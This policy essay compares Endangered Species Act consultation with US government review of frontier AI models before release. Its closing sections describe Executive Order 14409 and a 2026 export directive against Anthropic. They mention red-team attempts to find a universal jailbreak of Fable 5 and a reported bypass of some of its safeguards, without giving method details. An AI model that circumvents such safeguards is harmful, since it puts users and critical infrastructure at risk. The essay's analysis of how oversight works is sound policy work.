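# Making government review of frontier AI models before release more than a formality: lessons from Endangered Species Act consultation

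## How does Endangered Species Act consultation work, and when does a consultation constrain anything?

The Endangered Species Act, passed in 1973, is the main US law against extinction. It protects more than 1,650 US species, according to Evansen, Li and Malcom's *Same law, diverging practice* (2020). Section 7 of the Act applies only to the federal government. Before a federal agency builds, funds or permits something that may affect a protected species, it must consult an expert wildlife agency about the danger, a procedure called Section 7 consultation. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles consultations on land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) handles those on sea life and most fish that migrate between rivers and the ocean. The two agencies, known together as the Services, have carried out hundreds of thousands of consultations.

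The US government has also recently begun to review some of the most capable AI models before their developers release them, mainly because such models can help people break into computer systems. Section 7 has five decades of data, rules and court cases, which bear on a problem that any review of this kind faces, that officials can complete every step without changing the decision.

### A dam permit, step by step

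Suppose a water district wants to build a small dam on a river where threatened steelhead trout spawn. The district, as the applicant, needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to put rock and concrete in the river. That makes the Corps the action agency, meaning the federal agency that plans to carry out, fund or permit the action under review. Because steelhead migrate to the sea, the reviewer is the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS).

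Section 7 applies to the dam because the district needs a federal permit. The consultation rules in eCFR's *50 CFR Part 402* (2025) define an action as anything a federal agency authorizes, funds or carries out, in whole or in part, and they apply only where the agency has some discretion. If the district could build its dam without a federal permit or federal money, no agency would have to consult, even if the dam killed many fish.

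The Corps makes the first decision alone. If it concludes that the dam will have "no effect" on protected species, the project goes ahead without the Services, as Evans, Malcom and Li explain in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (2019). If NMFS hears about the dam and disagrees, it can write to the Corps and ask for a consultation, but under the rules this is only a request. "No effect" would be hard to defend for a dam across a spawning river, so the Corps finds that the dam "may affect" steelhead. This standard is easy to meet, and meeting it triggers the duty to consult.

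Next the Corps asks NMFS for a list of the protected species in the area. A dam would normally count as a major construction project, and for those the rules require a biological assessment, which is a study of the likely effects on the species. The Corps can write the assessment itself or appoint someone else to do it. It may appoint the water district, so the first full account of the harm can come from the party that wants to build the dam. If someone else writes the assessment, the Corps must supervise the work, review it independently and take responsibility for it. The Corps largely decides what the assessment contains, which may include a site inspection, the views of experts and a look at alternative designs.

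Meanwhile, the Corps and NMFS discuss the project. The rules call all discussion and correspondence before the full procedure starts "informal consultation", and it is optional. NMFS may suggest changes at this stage, such as a fish ladder or a ban on work in the river during the spawning season. The two agencies are trying to settle whether the dam is "likely to adversely affect" steelhead, which is a stricter test than "may affect". The Corps makes the determination, but a finding of "not likely" counts only if NMFS agrees in writing. If NMFS agrees, the consultation is over and the Corps can issue the permit. About four in five of the consultations NMFS recorded between 2000 and mid-2017 were informal.

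Suppose the fish ladder helps, but the dam would still warm the water and kill some young steelhead. Formal consultation then begins. The Corps sends NMFS a written request that describes the dam's purpose, timing, location and components, along with the best data available. NMFS first evaluates the current status of the species and the "environmental baseline", which is the condition of the species in the affected area without the project. It then works out the effects of the dam and of future state and private activities that are reasonably certain to take place nearby. Finally, it adds these effects to the baseline and judges what the total means for the species. NMFS has to discuss its analysis with the Corps and the district, and the Corps can ask to see a draft. Consultation has a statutory time limit, and until it is finished neither the Corps nor the district may make irreversible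 commitments that would rule out a less harmful design.

The result is a biological opinion, the written finding on whether the action is likely to jeopardize the species. Jeopardy is a demanding standard, met only if the dam can reasonably be expected to "reduce appreciably the likelihood of both the survival and recovery" of the species in the wild. The test applies to the species as a whole (or a legally defined population of it), so a dam that kills a couple of hundred young fish a year could fall far short of jeopardy.

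If NMFS finds no jeopardy, the Corps may grant the permit. The opinion will usually come with an incidental take statement. "Take", the Act's word for killing, harming, harassing or capturing a protected animal, is otherwise illegal. The statement protects the Corps and the district from liability for a limited amount of unintended take, as long as they follow its conditions. Those conditions can change how the district builds and runs the dam, even when the opinion is favourable.

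When NMFS finds jeopardy, it must suggest a reasonable and prudent alternative if there is one. This is a changed version of the project that avoids jeopardy, still serves the project's purpose, is economically and technologically feasible, and falls within the Corps's legal authority. For the dam, it might be a lower wall, or releases of cold water timed to the migration. The Corps can then permit that version. If no such alternative exists, the dam cannot go ahead without violating the Act unless a Cabinet-level body, the Endangered Species Committee, grants an exemption, which it very rarely does. A finished consultation can reopen (called "reinitiation" in the rules) if the facts, the project or the law changes.

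These steps have long been stable, but some of their definitions are in dispute. *Endangered Species Act Evolving?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that a federal court in California annulled several of the consultation rules on 30 March 2026, including the definition of "effects of the action", which governs how much harm NMFS can attribute to a project like the dam. The older wording applies until the Services issue new rules. They had already proposed some in November 2025, in *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service, 2025). Among other changes, the proposal would stop the Services from using an incidental take statement to make a builder compensate for dead fish, for instance by restoring habitat elsewhere. *A timeline of Trump administration moves to weaken endangered species protections*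 (Reuters, 2026), which runs to 21 September, lists no final version.

A separate rule of July 2026 removed habitat destruction from the meaning of "harm". The consultancy Environmental Science Associates, in *An overview of the final rule rescinding the federal definition of harm* (2026), notes that the rule leaves section 7 consultation in place. The rule may still weaken consultation indirectly. Reuters reported that in September the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service told staff that a prohibited take occurs only when someone intentionally directs it at a particular animal. If that reading survives, a builder whose project kills animals by accident has much less need for protection from liability, and less reason to accept the conditions attached to it. Twenty states and Washington, D.C., are challenging the new definition in court.

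### Two duties in one sentence

All of this machinery rests on one sentence of the statute, section 7(a)(2). In the U.S. Code, it tells each agency to "insure" that what it does is "not likely to jeopardize the continued existence of" a protected species, and to do this "in consultation with and with the assistance of the Secretary". The same sentence forbids the destruction or adverse modification of habitat that the government has designated as critical. (The Secretary is the Secretary of the Interior or of Commerce, and both have handed the job to the Services.)

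The agency has a procedural duty to consult and a substantive duty to avoid jeopardy, and it can break either one while meeting the other. If the Corps permits the dam without consulting NMFS, it has broken the law even if the steelhead turn out to be fine. It also breaks the law if it consults properly but then permits a dam that is likely to wipe out the population. Both duties fall on the Corps. NMFS gives its opinion, but the acting agency must "insure" that its action avoids jeopardy.

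Section 7 differs from the better-known kind of environmental review because it imposes a substantive duty. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, consider alternatives and publish what they find, but not to choose the less harmful option. The Supreme Court settled this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), holding that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. Under NEPA alone, the Corps could publish a thorough study showing that the dam would wipe out the steelhead, explain why the water was worth the loss, and issue the permit.

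The same documents can serve both NEPA and the Endangered Species Act. The consultation rules let the Corps submit its NEPA analysis in place of a separate project description, and the statute lets it prepare the biological assessment as part of its NEPA work. But under the rules, satisfying NEPA does not fulfill either of the section 7 duties. The same study of a dam, regardless of its quality, could therefore leave the Corps free to proceed under NEPA but not under the Endangered Species Act.

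NEPA can still lead to better plans. Publishing an unfavorable finding can embarrass an agency into improving its plan, and officials sometimes learn things from their own studies. But any change depends on the agency's willingness to make it.

### When a consultation constrains

A substantive legal duty does not guarantee that a given consultation has any effect. A workable test is whether the review could have led to a different action and whether anyone would then have had to comply. If both are true, the consultation constrained the agency. A consultation is pro forma if the agencies carry it out but it could not have changed the decision.

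A consultation constrains an agency if different findings could have changed what the agency did, so an approval alone doesn't show whether the agency was constrained. If NMFS studies the dam properly, finds no jeopardy and lets it proceed unaltered, the consultation still constrained the Corps, because worse evidence would have led to a different dam or no dam. The consultation would not have constrained the Corps if the district had poured the foundations before NMFS began its review, or if the Corps could lawfully ignore a jeopardy opinion. The paperwork might look identical in all three cases.

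Informal consultation is an awkward case for this test. When NMFS suggests a fish ladder, the Corps can refuse. But NMFS can then withhold its written agreement, which sends the dam to formal consultation, where a jeopardy finding is possible. The suggestion is more than advice only because formal consultation can follow.

Some consultations have been close to pro forma. Evansen and colleagues scored the completeness of documents for a sample of consultations from 2008 to 2015 on Army Corps projects in Florida that could affect sea turtles. They noticed that the Fish and Wildlife Service's South Florida office had answered some requests for agreement by putting a sticker of consent on the request itself, with no analysis or other documentation.

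This falls a little short of proof that the reviews were a formality. A biologist may have read each request with care, used the sticker to save time on easy cases, and been ready to write a stern letter about a bad one. In that case the review was real even though the record was empty. Nobody outside the office can tell whether that happened, which is itself a serious fault. Evansen and colleagues assume that a more complete document will lead to better conservation, which is reasonable up to a point. But a long and careful opinion is evidence only that the reviewer examined the project, not that anyone had to act on the opinion.

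### Effects that leave no trace in the record

Some effects of consultation are visible. The district builds a lower dam, or the Corps refuses the permit, and the file records the reason. Other effects come earlier. The district's engineers know that NMFS will examine the dam, so they include the fish ladder in the design before they file anything.

The rules encourage this. A developer that has not yet applied for a permit can ask for early consultation, which is officially intended to prevent conflicts, and NMFS can later confirm the resulting preliminary opinion. When formal consultation starts, the Corps describes the project with any protective measures already included, and NMFS assesses the project as described. A dam that the engineers made less harmful in advance therefore gets a "no jeopardy" opinion, and on paper the review appears to have changed nothing.

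This makes low counts of adverse findings very hard to interpret. Evans and colleagues found that only 0.3% of NMFS consultations between 2000 and 2017 ended in a jeopardy finding. The rate could be low because federal projects seldom threaten whole species, because agencies revise their plans to reduce harm beforehand, because NMFS is reluctant to say no, or because of some mixture of these. It also leaves out abandoned projects, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allows an agency to end a consultation at any stage by giving written notice that the action is unlikely to happen. If the district gives up on its dam because the draft opinion looks bad, the consultation ends without a jeopardy finding.

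The argument that consultation works through anticipation is also suspiciously convenient, because defenders of any empty procedure can say that it works invisibly. The claim is credible only with evidence, such as earlier drafts of the plan or a comparison with similar projects that escaped review.

The district could also promise a fish ladder, get its opinion and never build the ladder, which would leave the steelhead no better off. Under a 2019 rule, a builder that proposed measures to reduce harm did not have to demonstrate further that it had binding plans to carry them out. The California court annulled that provision too, as Ibrahim reports, but the Services have proposed to bring it back.

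### The same question for AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Release means making the model available outside the company that developed it. The company might give access to a few partners, sell access to customers while keeping the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Before any of this, the developer or a government body can run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software.

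A government body that reviews a model before release is in a similar position to NMFS with the dam. Another party wants to go ahead, often for good reasons, and has a schedule. The reviewer is an expert in one kind of harm, and the evidence about that harm is incomplete when the decision is due. Some decisions are also permanent. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Government testers could therefore run excellent evaluations and write a careful report without affecting anything, because the launch date was fixed or because nobody had to act on the findings. The counterfactual test applies unchanged to these reviews, including those under Executive Order 14409, which concerns models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

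The comparison is far from perfect. Section 7 binds federal agencies, and it reaches a private builder only when the builder needs a federal permit or federal money. AI developers are private companies, so the government needs another source of legal authority over them. NMFS also works from a public list of species and a legal definition of jeopardy, whereas a security reviewer may be looking for an ability that nobody has thought to test for. And an AI model, unlike a dam, can be out of date within months.

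Still, the dam review could have become an empty exercise at several points, each of which has a counterpart in AI. The Corps could have declared "no effect" and never contacted NMFS, so it matters which actions trigger a review, who decides whether one is triggered, and who conducts it. NMFS could have received the file too late for the design to change. If the data on steelhead were limited, the outcome could have depended on whether the Corps had to show that the dam was safe or NMFS had to show that it was dangerous. NMFS could have lacked the power to insist on a different dam, or someone above both agencies could have overruled it. And if the two agencies had agreed to an inadequate review, the steelhead's prospects would have depended on whether anyone outside the government could sue.

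## How often has consultation changed what agencies did?

Consultation has almost never stopped a project, and in recent decades the Services have seldom found jeopardy. Nobody has counted how many projects changed in smaller ways, so we can't tell from the record how often consultation alters a decision. There is good evidence, however, that expert reviewers catch dangers other agencies miss.

Nearly all the modern statistics come from a few researchers at Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group that campaigns for the Act. They worked from the Services' own databases. Their critics mostly accept the counts but dispute the conclusions.

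### What NMFS caught

Evans and colleagues analyzed all 24,893 consultations that NMFS recorded between January 2000 and June 2017. Of these, 4,934 were formal, and 72 of the formal ones (1.5%) ended in a jeopardy finding. All 72 projects could go ahead under a reasonable and prudent alternative. Fisheries management and pest control led to jeopardy findings more often than other kinds of work.

The NMFS database is unusually informative because it records both the conclusion each agency proposed and the one NMFS reached. The two agreed 79% of the time. When they disagreed, the agency had understated the harm in 71% of cases. In 22 consultations, an agency had judged that its action was unlikely to harm a species or would not affect it, but NMFS found that the action would jeopardize that species. Those 22 consultations involved 14 species and made up nearly a third of all consultations that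 ended in a jeopardy finding.

This is the best statistical evidence that consultation matters. Without it, the agencies would have had no reason to study those species further. Some of the 22 projects might have received a full review anyway, because an agency that overlooks the danger to one species may recognize the danger to another. Evans and colleagues also assume that NMFS was right whenever it disagreed, which they had no data to check. But they read the biological opinions behind the jeopardy findings instead of relying on the database, so the count is reliable.

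The 71% figure is less reliable. The published paper has a table of about 91,000 findings on individual species, and its cells add up to 84% agreement, with agencies overstating the harm in about three-quarters of the disagreements. The figures may differ because they count different things. *Data indicate the importance of expert agencies in conservation policy* (Evans, Malcom and Li 2018), a preprint of the study, gave the percentages as shares of consultations, and a single consultation can cover many species. Most of the overstatements were trivial. In almost two-thirds of them, the agency thought harm was possible but unlikely, and NMFS thought there would be no effect.

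It is unclear whether agencies usually understate harm, and they don't all do so. The Environmental Protection Agency and the National Park Service tended to understate it, while the Army Corps of Engineers, which consulted far more often than any other agency, tended to overstate it. Overstating harm wastes time. Evans and colleagues found that 159 formal consultations on waterway projects had been unnecessary. But a reviewer who catches 22 serious mistakes may be worth having even if most of the agencies' errors overstate harm.

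### Two findings in seven years

The Fish and Wildlife Service handles far more cases than NMFS and finds jeopardy far less often. Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Service recorded from January 2008 through April 2015. Of these, 6,829 were formal, and only two ended in a jeopardy finding.

One of the two concerned the Forest Service's use of fire retardant on national forests. HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act* reports that the retardant threatened 45 species or their critical habitat. A court rejected the decision in 2011, and after the Forest Service revised the project, a new consultation found no jeopardy. The other concerned the delta smelt, a small fish that lives where California's Central Valley projects pump water for farms and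 cities. Those projects continued under a reasonable and prudent alternative.

Malcom and Li concluded that no project was "stopped or extensively altered" because of a jeopardy finding, but what counts as "extensively" is a matter of opinion. HeraldNet called the changes to the water project minor, while farmers who received less irrigation water blamed the government for creating a drought. Changing a project through consultation also may not save the species. The smelt still did badly, and High Country News, a magazine that covers the American West, reported that biologists later sampled 40 sites over four days and netted six fish.

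Per formal consultation, NMFS found jeopardy about fifty times as often as the Fish and Wildlife Service. Part of the gap may be biological. NMFS deals with many small populations of Pacific salmon and steelhead, which the law protects separately, and a project can more easily endanger one small population than a whole species. Workload may also contribute. NMFS recorded about 1,400 consultations a year, against about 12,000 for the Fish and Wildlife Service. Evans and colleagues suggest that the lighter load may give NMFS more time to analyze a project and more confidence in defending a jeopardy finding.

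The two Services' documents also differ in how well they follow the Services' own handbook. Evansen and colleagues, whose Florida sample included the sticker approvals, used the handbook to score documents from 123 consultations on sea turtles, which both Services review. The odds of a higher score were 1.4 times as great for NMFS, though the scorers knew which Service had written each document, which may have influenced them a little. The Fish and Wildlife Service receives about as much money for its endangered species program as NMFS does, but is responsible for 15 times as many species. It finished 80% of its formal consultations within the standard 135 days, while NMFS finished 30%.

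Neither Service did well at tracking the combined harm from multiple projects. Six of the seven biologists whom Evansen and colleagues interviewed kept or tried to keep a running tally of the animals that earlier opinions had allowed projects to kill or injure, in one case on a whiteboard. Yet only three of the 123 consultations used such a tally to analyze a new project. Many approvals that were each reasonable by themselves could together cause a species to decline without any jeopardy finding.

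### Jeopardy used to be a common finding

The Fish and Wildlife Service was once more willing to find jeopardy. Clark (2016), then the head of Defenders of Wildlife, cites a count of 173 jeopardy findings from 1979 to 1981. The two main accounts for 1987 to 1991 are a 1992 study, which Malcom's co-author summarized for a House subcommittee (Li (2017), in *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li*), and *Reflections on the Endangered Species Act*, a mid-1990s essay by the legal scholar Oliver Houck that covers five years of consultations.

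| Period and reviewer | Source | All consultations | Formal | Jeopardy findings | Share of formal | Projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–81, Fish and Wildlife Service | Clark; High Country News | 10,762 | not given | 173 | 8.9% | 2 |
| 1987–91, Fish and Wildlife Service | Li | 73,560 | 2,000 | 350 | 17.5% | 18 |
| Five years to the early 1990s, Fish and Wildlife Service | Houck | nearly 100,000 | 2,719 | 352 | 12.9% | 54 |
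| 2000–17, NMFS | Evans and colleagues | 24,893 | 4,934 | 72 | 1.5% | 0 |
| 2008–15, Fish and Wildlife Service | Malcom and Li | 88,290 | 6,829 | 2 | 0.03% | 0 |

Li and Houck nearly agree on jeopardy findings but differ by a factor of three on how many projects ended, perhaps because they counted projects differently. Many of Houck's 54 were permits for marinas in Florida waters where manatees live. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also examined both Services for fiscal years 1987 to 1991. GAO's *Endangered Species Act* (1992) reported that almost 90% of consultations ended without a jeopardy finding, which fits Houck's numbers if GAO counted only formal consultations.

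The decline in jeopardy findings remains even after excluding the few large proposals that produced many of the older ones. Houck attributes 126 of the 352 findings to two proposals, a group of pesticide approvals and a group of timber sales, while Li attributes 63% of the 350 to two consultations. Without these, the rate is still roughly 6 to 9% of formal consultations, at least two hundred times the rate for 2008 to 2015.

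Formal consultations also rose from about 3% of all consultations to almost 8%, so the later group probably included more mild cases. But jeopardy findings fell about two-hundredfold even as a share of *all* consultations, so the decline at the Fish and Wildlife Service is real. At NMFS, Evans and colleagues found no trend in the jeopardy rate between 2000 and 2017.

Jeopardy rates also depend heavily on which species are counted. Owen (2012), in *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms*, built a database of over 4,000 biological opinions. According to Li, both Services issued these opinions between 2005 and 2009, all concerned fish, and 7.2% found jeopardy. Figures for the jeopardy rate in consultation range from 0.002% to 17.5%, so quoting a single rate means choosing among them.

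### Why did jeopardy become so rare?

The decline could come from early negotiation over plans, from harmless projects, or from a growing reluctance to find jeopardy. Political pressure or a shortage of money could explain that reluctance. HeraldNet reported that Li thought better planning, better negotiation and weaker enforcement had probably all contributed.

Outcome counts can't separate these explanations. A record of ninety-nine approvals and one jeopardy finding for a hundred dam permits could arise in different ways. Perhaps twenty of the original designs would have endangered the steelhead, and engineers fixed nineteen of them after talking to NMFS. Perhaps an overworked NMFS approved those nineteen without any fixes. Or perhaps only one design was ever dangerous.

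Evidence that the counts leave out could help distinguish between the explanations. If negotiation is responsible, early drafts should be more harmful than the plans that agencies finally submit, and the improvements should follow contact with the Services. Some cases look like this. Li describes a 2013 conservation plan by the Army Corps for the lower Mississippi River. The plan was not binding, but five months later the Corps committed to its measures in a consultation on flood control and navigation, and the Fish and Wildlife Service found no jeopardy. In a broader example, Evans and colleagues report fewer jeopardy findings for fishery management than they expected for several kinds of Pacific salmon, which they attribute to a federal rule that set numerical standards for fishery plans in advance.

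If pressure and thin budgets keep jeopardy findings rare, final opinions should differ from the conclusions of the Services' biologists, most of all on controversial projects, and busy offices should find jeopardy less often than well-staffed ones. In 2012 the Fish and Wildlife Service urged the Bureau of Land Management to reject a solar plant in the Mojave Desert because it would cut a corridor between populations of threatened desert tortoises. High Country News reports that two years later the Service found that the same project would not jeopardize them. Li thought the original concern justified a jeopardy finding and said that officials need political capital to defend one. Defenders of Wildlife sued, so Li was not a neutral observer. If the developer had improved the design enough in those two years, the case would be a success for negotiation. The count of jeopardy findings can't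 distinguish these explanations, because it is zero either way.

Pressure can also weaken an opinion without removing the jeopardy finding. In testimony on a plan to build telescopes on Mount Graham in Arizona, GAO (1990) said the Fish and Wildlife Service had based its opinion partly on non-biological information, including the demands of a university. Government reports had concluded that building on one peak posed an unacceptable risk to the endangered red squirrel, and GAO called the alternative that allowed construction there questionable. The Service therefore faced pressure before 2008, when jeopardy findings were still common. For pressure to explain their later decline, it must have grown, or the Service must have become less able to resist it. Li's testimony gives some support to the budget half of the explanation, because Congress provided less consultation money per protected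 species in 2015 than in 2001, after adjusting for inflation.

If projects had become harmless, independent biologists who saw the original plans would also find little danger, and similar projects that escaped review would do little damage. Most consultations do concern routine work, such as docks and dredging, so harmlessness surely accounts for many of the approvals. It is a less convincing explanation of the decline, because the Fish and Wildlife Service conducted roughly twice as many formal consultations a year in 2008 to 2015 as in 1987 to 1991, and formal consultation is for projects that are likely to cause some harm. The 22 cases also show that NMFS saw danger in some of the plans that looked harmless.

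Negotiation and pressure probably both contributed, and the databases behind these studies don't show which mattered more.

### Too expensive or too weak?

Industry and conservationists have both used the rarity of jeopardy findings to support their positions. Clark wrote that claims of economic harm from the Act have no basis in fact, and cited Malcom and Li as proof. According to Li, the median informal consultation took 13 days and the median formal one took 62 days, and only 20% of formal consultations took more than 135 days.

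Lawyers who advise on the Act replied with a letter in the same journal, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations reveals nothing* (Glen, Wahlberg and colleagues, 2016). They had no reason to doubt the main findings, but said that researchers had done little empirical work on the costs and benefits of consultation. Nossaman, a law firm whose attorneys helped draft the letter, adds that a short consultation can cost more than a long one. The Fish and Wildlife Service also decides when formal consultation begins, so a developer can spend months preparing studies before it does. GAO had already noted in *Endangered Species* (2004) that the Services' databases omit the time and effort people spend on a project before that point.

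The lawyers are right that if agencies and developers avoid jeopardy by changing their plans early, the resulting redesign and delay also come early, and no database records them. Defenders of consultation can't count its unrecorded benefits and then treat the lack of recorded burdens as proof that it imposes few.

Large estimates of the Act's cost may be unreliable. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *"Whatever the Cost" of the Endangered Species Act, It's Huge* estimates the cost at tens or, more likely, hundreds of billions of dollars. The institute campaigns against regulation, and its figure covers the whole Act, including lost property value, so it is weak evidence of what consultation does. GAO's *Endangered Species* (1987) found that consultation had little or no effect on western water development, the subject of especially loud complaints, and that other problems, such as a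 lack of funding, often mattered more.

Many conservationists think consultation requires too little of agencies. Brandon (2015), in *The Availability of the Best Available Science*, describes the common criticism that section 7 has failed to protect species and produces "relatively few meaningful limitations on federal action". Houck, who defended the Act, made a similar observation about its effects. Most of the jeopardy findings in that count let projects proceed on modest terms, such as no dredging while eagles nest, speed limit signs where manatees swim, and a wider highway median so that wolves could pause while crossing.

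Modest conditions may still help, and they are far more common than jeopardy findings. In the Florida turtle sample, about 80% of the records from formal consultations included measures to limit the number of animals harmed, and about 70% of the informal ones included conditions on construction. Evans and colleagues seem to have had such conditions in mind when they revised their paper. The preprint stated that 99.7% of federal actions proceed "without substantial changes". The published version adds "because of a jeopardy finding", which makes the claim much narrower and is the only version their data support. Nobody knows how many of the Florida conditions the Army Corps would have imposed without consultation.

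We also don't know, in general, whether consultation leaves the animals better off. Defenders of Wildlife (2025) credits it with helping the Virginia northern flying squirrel recover from endangered status. That is plausible, but a species may recover after consultations for other reasons. Evans and colleagues said they could not assess whether consultation works because they lacked data on what later happened to the species.

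### What an AI reviewer should write down

A government body that reviews frontier models could easily end up in the same position, with a long list of completed reviews and no way to show what they achieved. It can avoid this by keeping a few records from the start, since they will be hard to reconstruct later.

The most important records are the developer's release plan before the review and the plan it finally carried out. Both should state the intended release date, who gets access, whether the developer will publish the weights, and which safeguards will be in place. A reviewer could then point to specific changes, such as a month's delay or a new restriction on cyber tasks, and the developer could say which it had already intended to make. Some developers might file an artificially reckless plan to look cooperative when they soften it. Internal documents dated before anyone contacted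 the reviewer would help expose this. They would also show some of the precautions that developers take because they expect a review.

The developer should also commit to its own conclusion about what the model can do before it sees the government's. Evans and colleagues could find the 22 cases because agencies had done the same. If a developer reports that its model cannot break into a well-defended network and the government's evaluation shows that it can, the review has plainly added information. The reviewer should record these comparisons both by capability and by model, because the NMFS figures show how much the result can depend on what is counted.

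The reviewing body should keep its technical staff's first written conclusion on file with the final one, and record who asked for any change and why. Without that record, an outsider could not tell whether a finding was softened because the developer fixed the problem or because somebody important complained. Much of this material would have to stay secret because it would describe ways to attack computer systems, but the reviewer could still publish how often its conclusions changed and why.

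For approvals, the file should also include the date testers got full access, the hours they spent and the tests they had no time to run, because a finding of no serious danger is much stronger evidence after two months of testing than after two days. The file should also list releases that developers delayed or abandoned during the review, which a count of final decisions would miss.

After release, someone has to check whether the developer kept its promises and whether people misused the model in ways the testers missed. The Fish and Wildlife Service neglected this kind of follow-up for decades. In 2009 GAO recommended that the Service build databases to track monitoring reports and the total harm it had authorized, and in 2017 Li was still asking Congress to fund them.

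Even good records don't show what would have happened without a review. One way to estimate this is to give a second team the original plans for some models, without the first team's conclusions, and see whether it reaches the same results. Comparing reviewed models with similar ones that weren't reviewed would also help, though developers release so few frontier models that the comparison would be rough. Almost 25,000 NMFS consultations yielded only 22 clear cases of a missed danger. A reviewer of a few dozen AI models can't rely on statistical patterns, so each file has to be detailed enough for an outsider to work out what the review changed.

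## How does the US government review frontier models before release today?

The US government reviews frontier models mostly by agreement with the companies that make them. Developers give officials early access, but no federal statute requires them to do so or to wait for the result. Officials can also pressure developers in other ways. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, a leading US developer, and the company had to withdraw its two newest models three days after releasing them.

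### Testing by agreement

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department test their major new models before and after release. The department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI and, before that, the US AI Safety Institute), runs the tests. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

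Developers often give the centre versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do when unrestricted. The arrangement has a weak legal basis. As of May 2026, Congress had not written the centre into law (Claims Journal, 2026). The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

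### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The push for more formal review followed Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 a preview version found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Officials told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a planned executive order, and an early draft would reportedly have made review mandatory. President Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that it made review voluntary and cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

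Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about computer security. Section 2 gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks and helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could work with the government to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. A model that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters a lot who gets it first. That concern helps explain the review set up in Section 3.

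Section 3(a) directs officials to develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets a secret threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. The order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not require them to publish anything.

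Section 3(b) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can find out whether a model still under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure that get the model before the public does.

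The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. It is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials the model for two days would still comply with the order.

Section 3 has no step after the testing. It sets no pass mark, requires no finding on whether the model is safe to release, and includes no procedure for when testers find something alarming. If Section 7 consultation worked this way, the Army Corps would send NMFS plans for a dam, NMFS would study them, and the process would end without a biological opinion.

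Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 of the White House order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also denies everyone any right to enforce the order in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

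The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. Meta was still out in June. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta*, described the White House urging the company to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others had done. The order gives no role to CAISI, which had been running the earlier evaluations, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about this from Axios' *AI+ Government*.

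### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public, with filters that send many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive programme.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours over a period of weeks trying to get past the model's safeguards before its launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The statement mentions no objection from the government at that stage.

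Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes both Sacks's account and the company's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

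At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers that day.

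The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can use one to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without first proposing a rule and inviting comments. The department had often used such letters to stop particular sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

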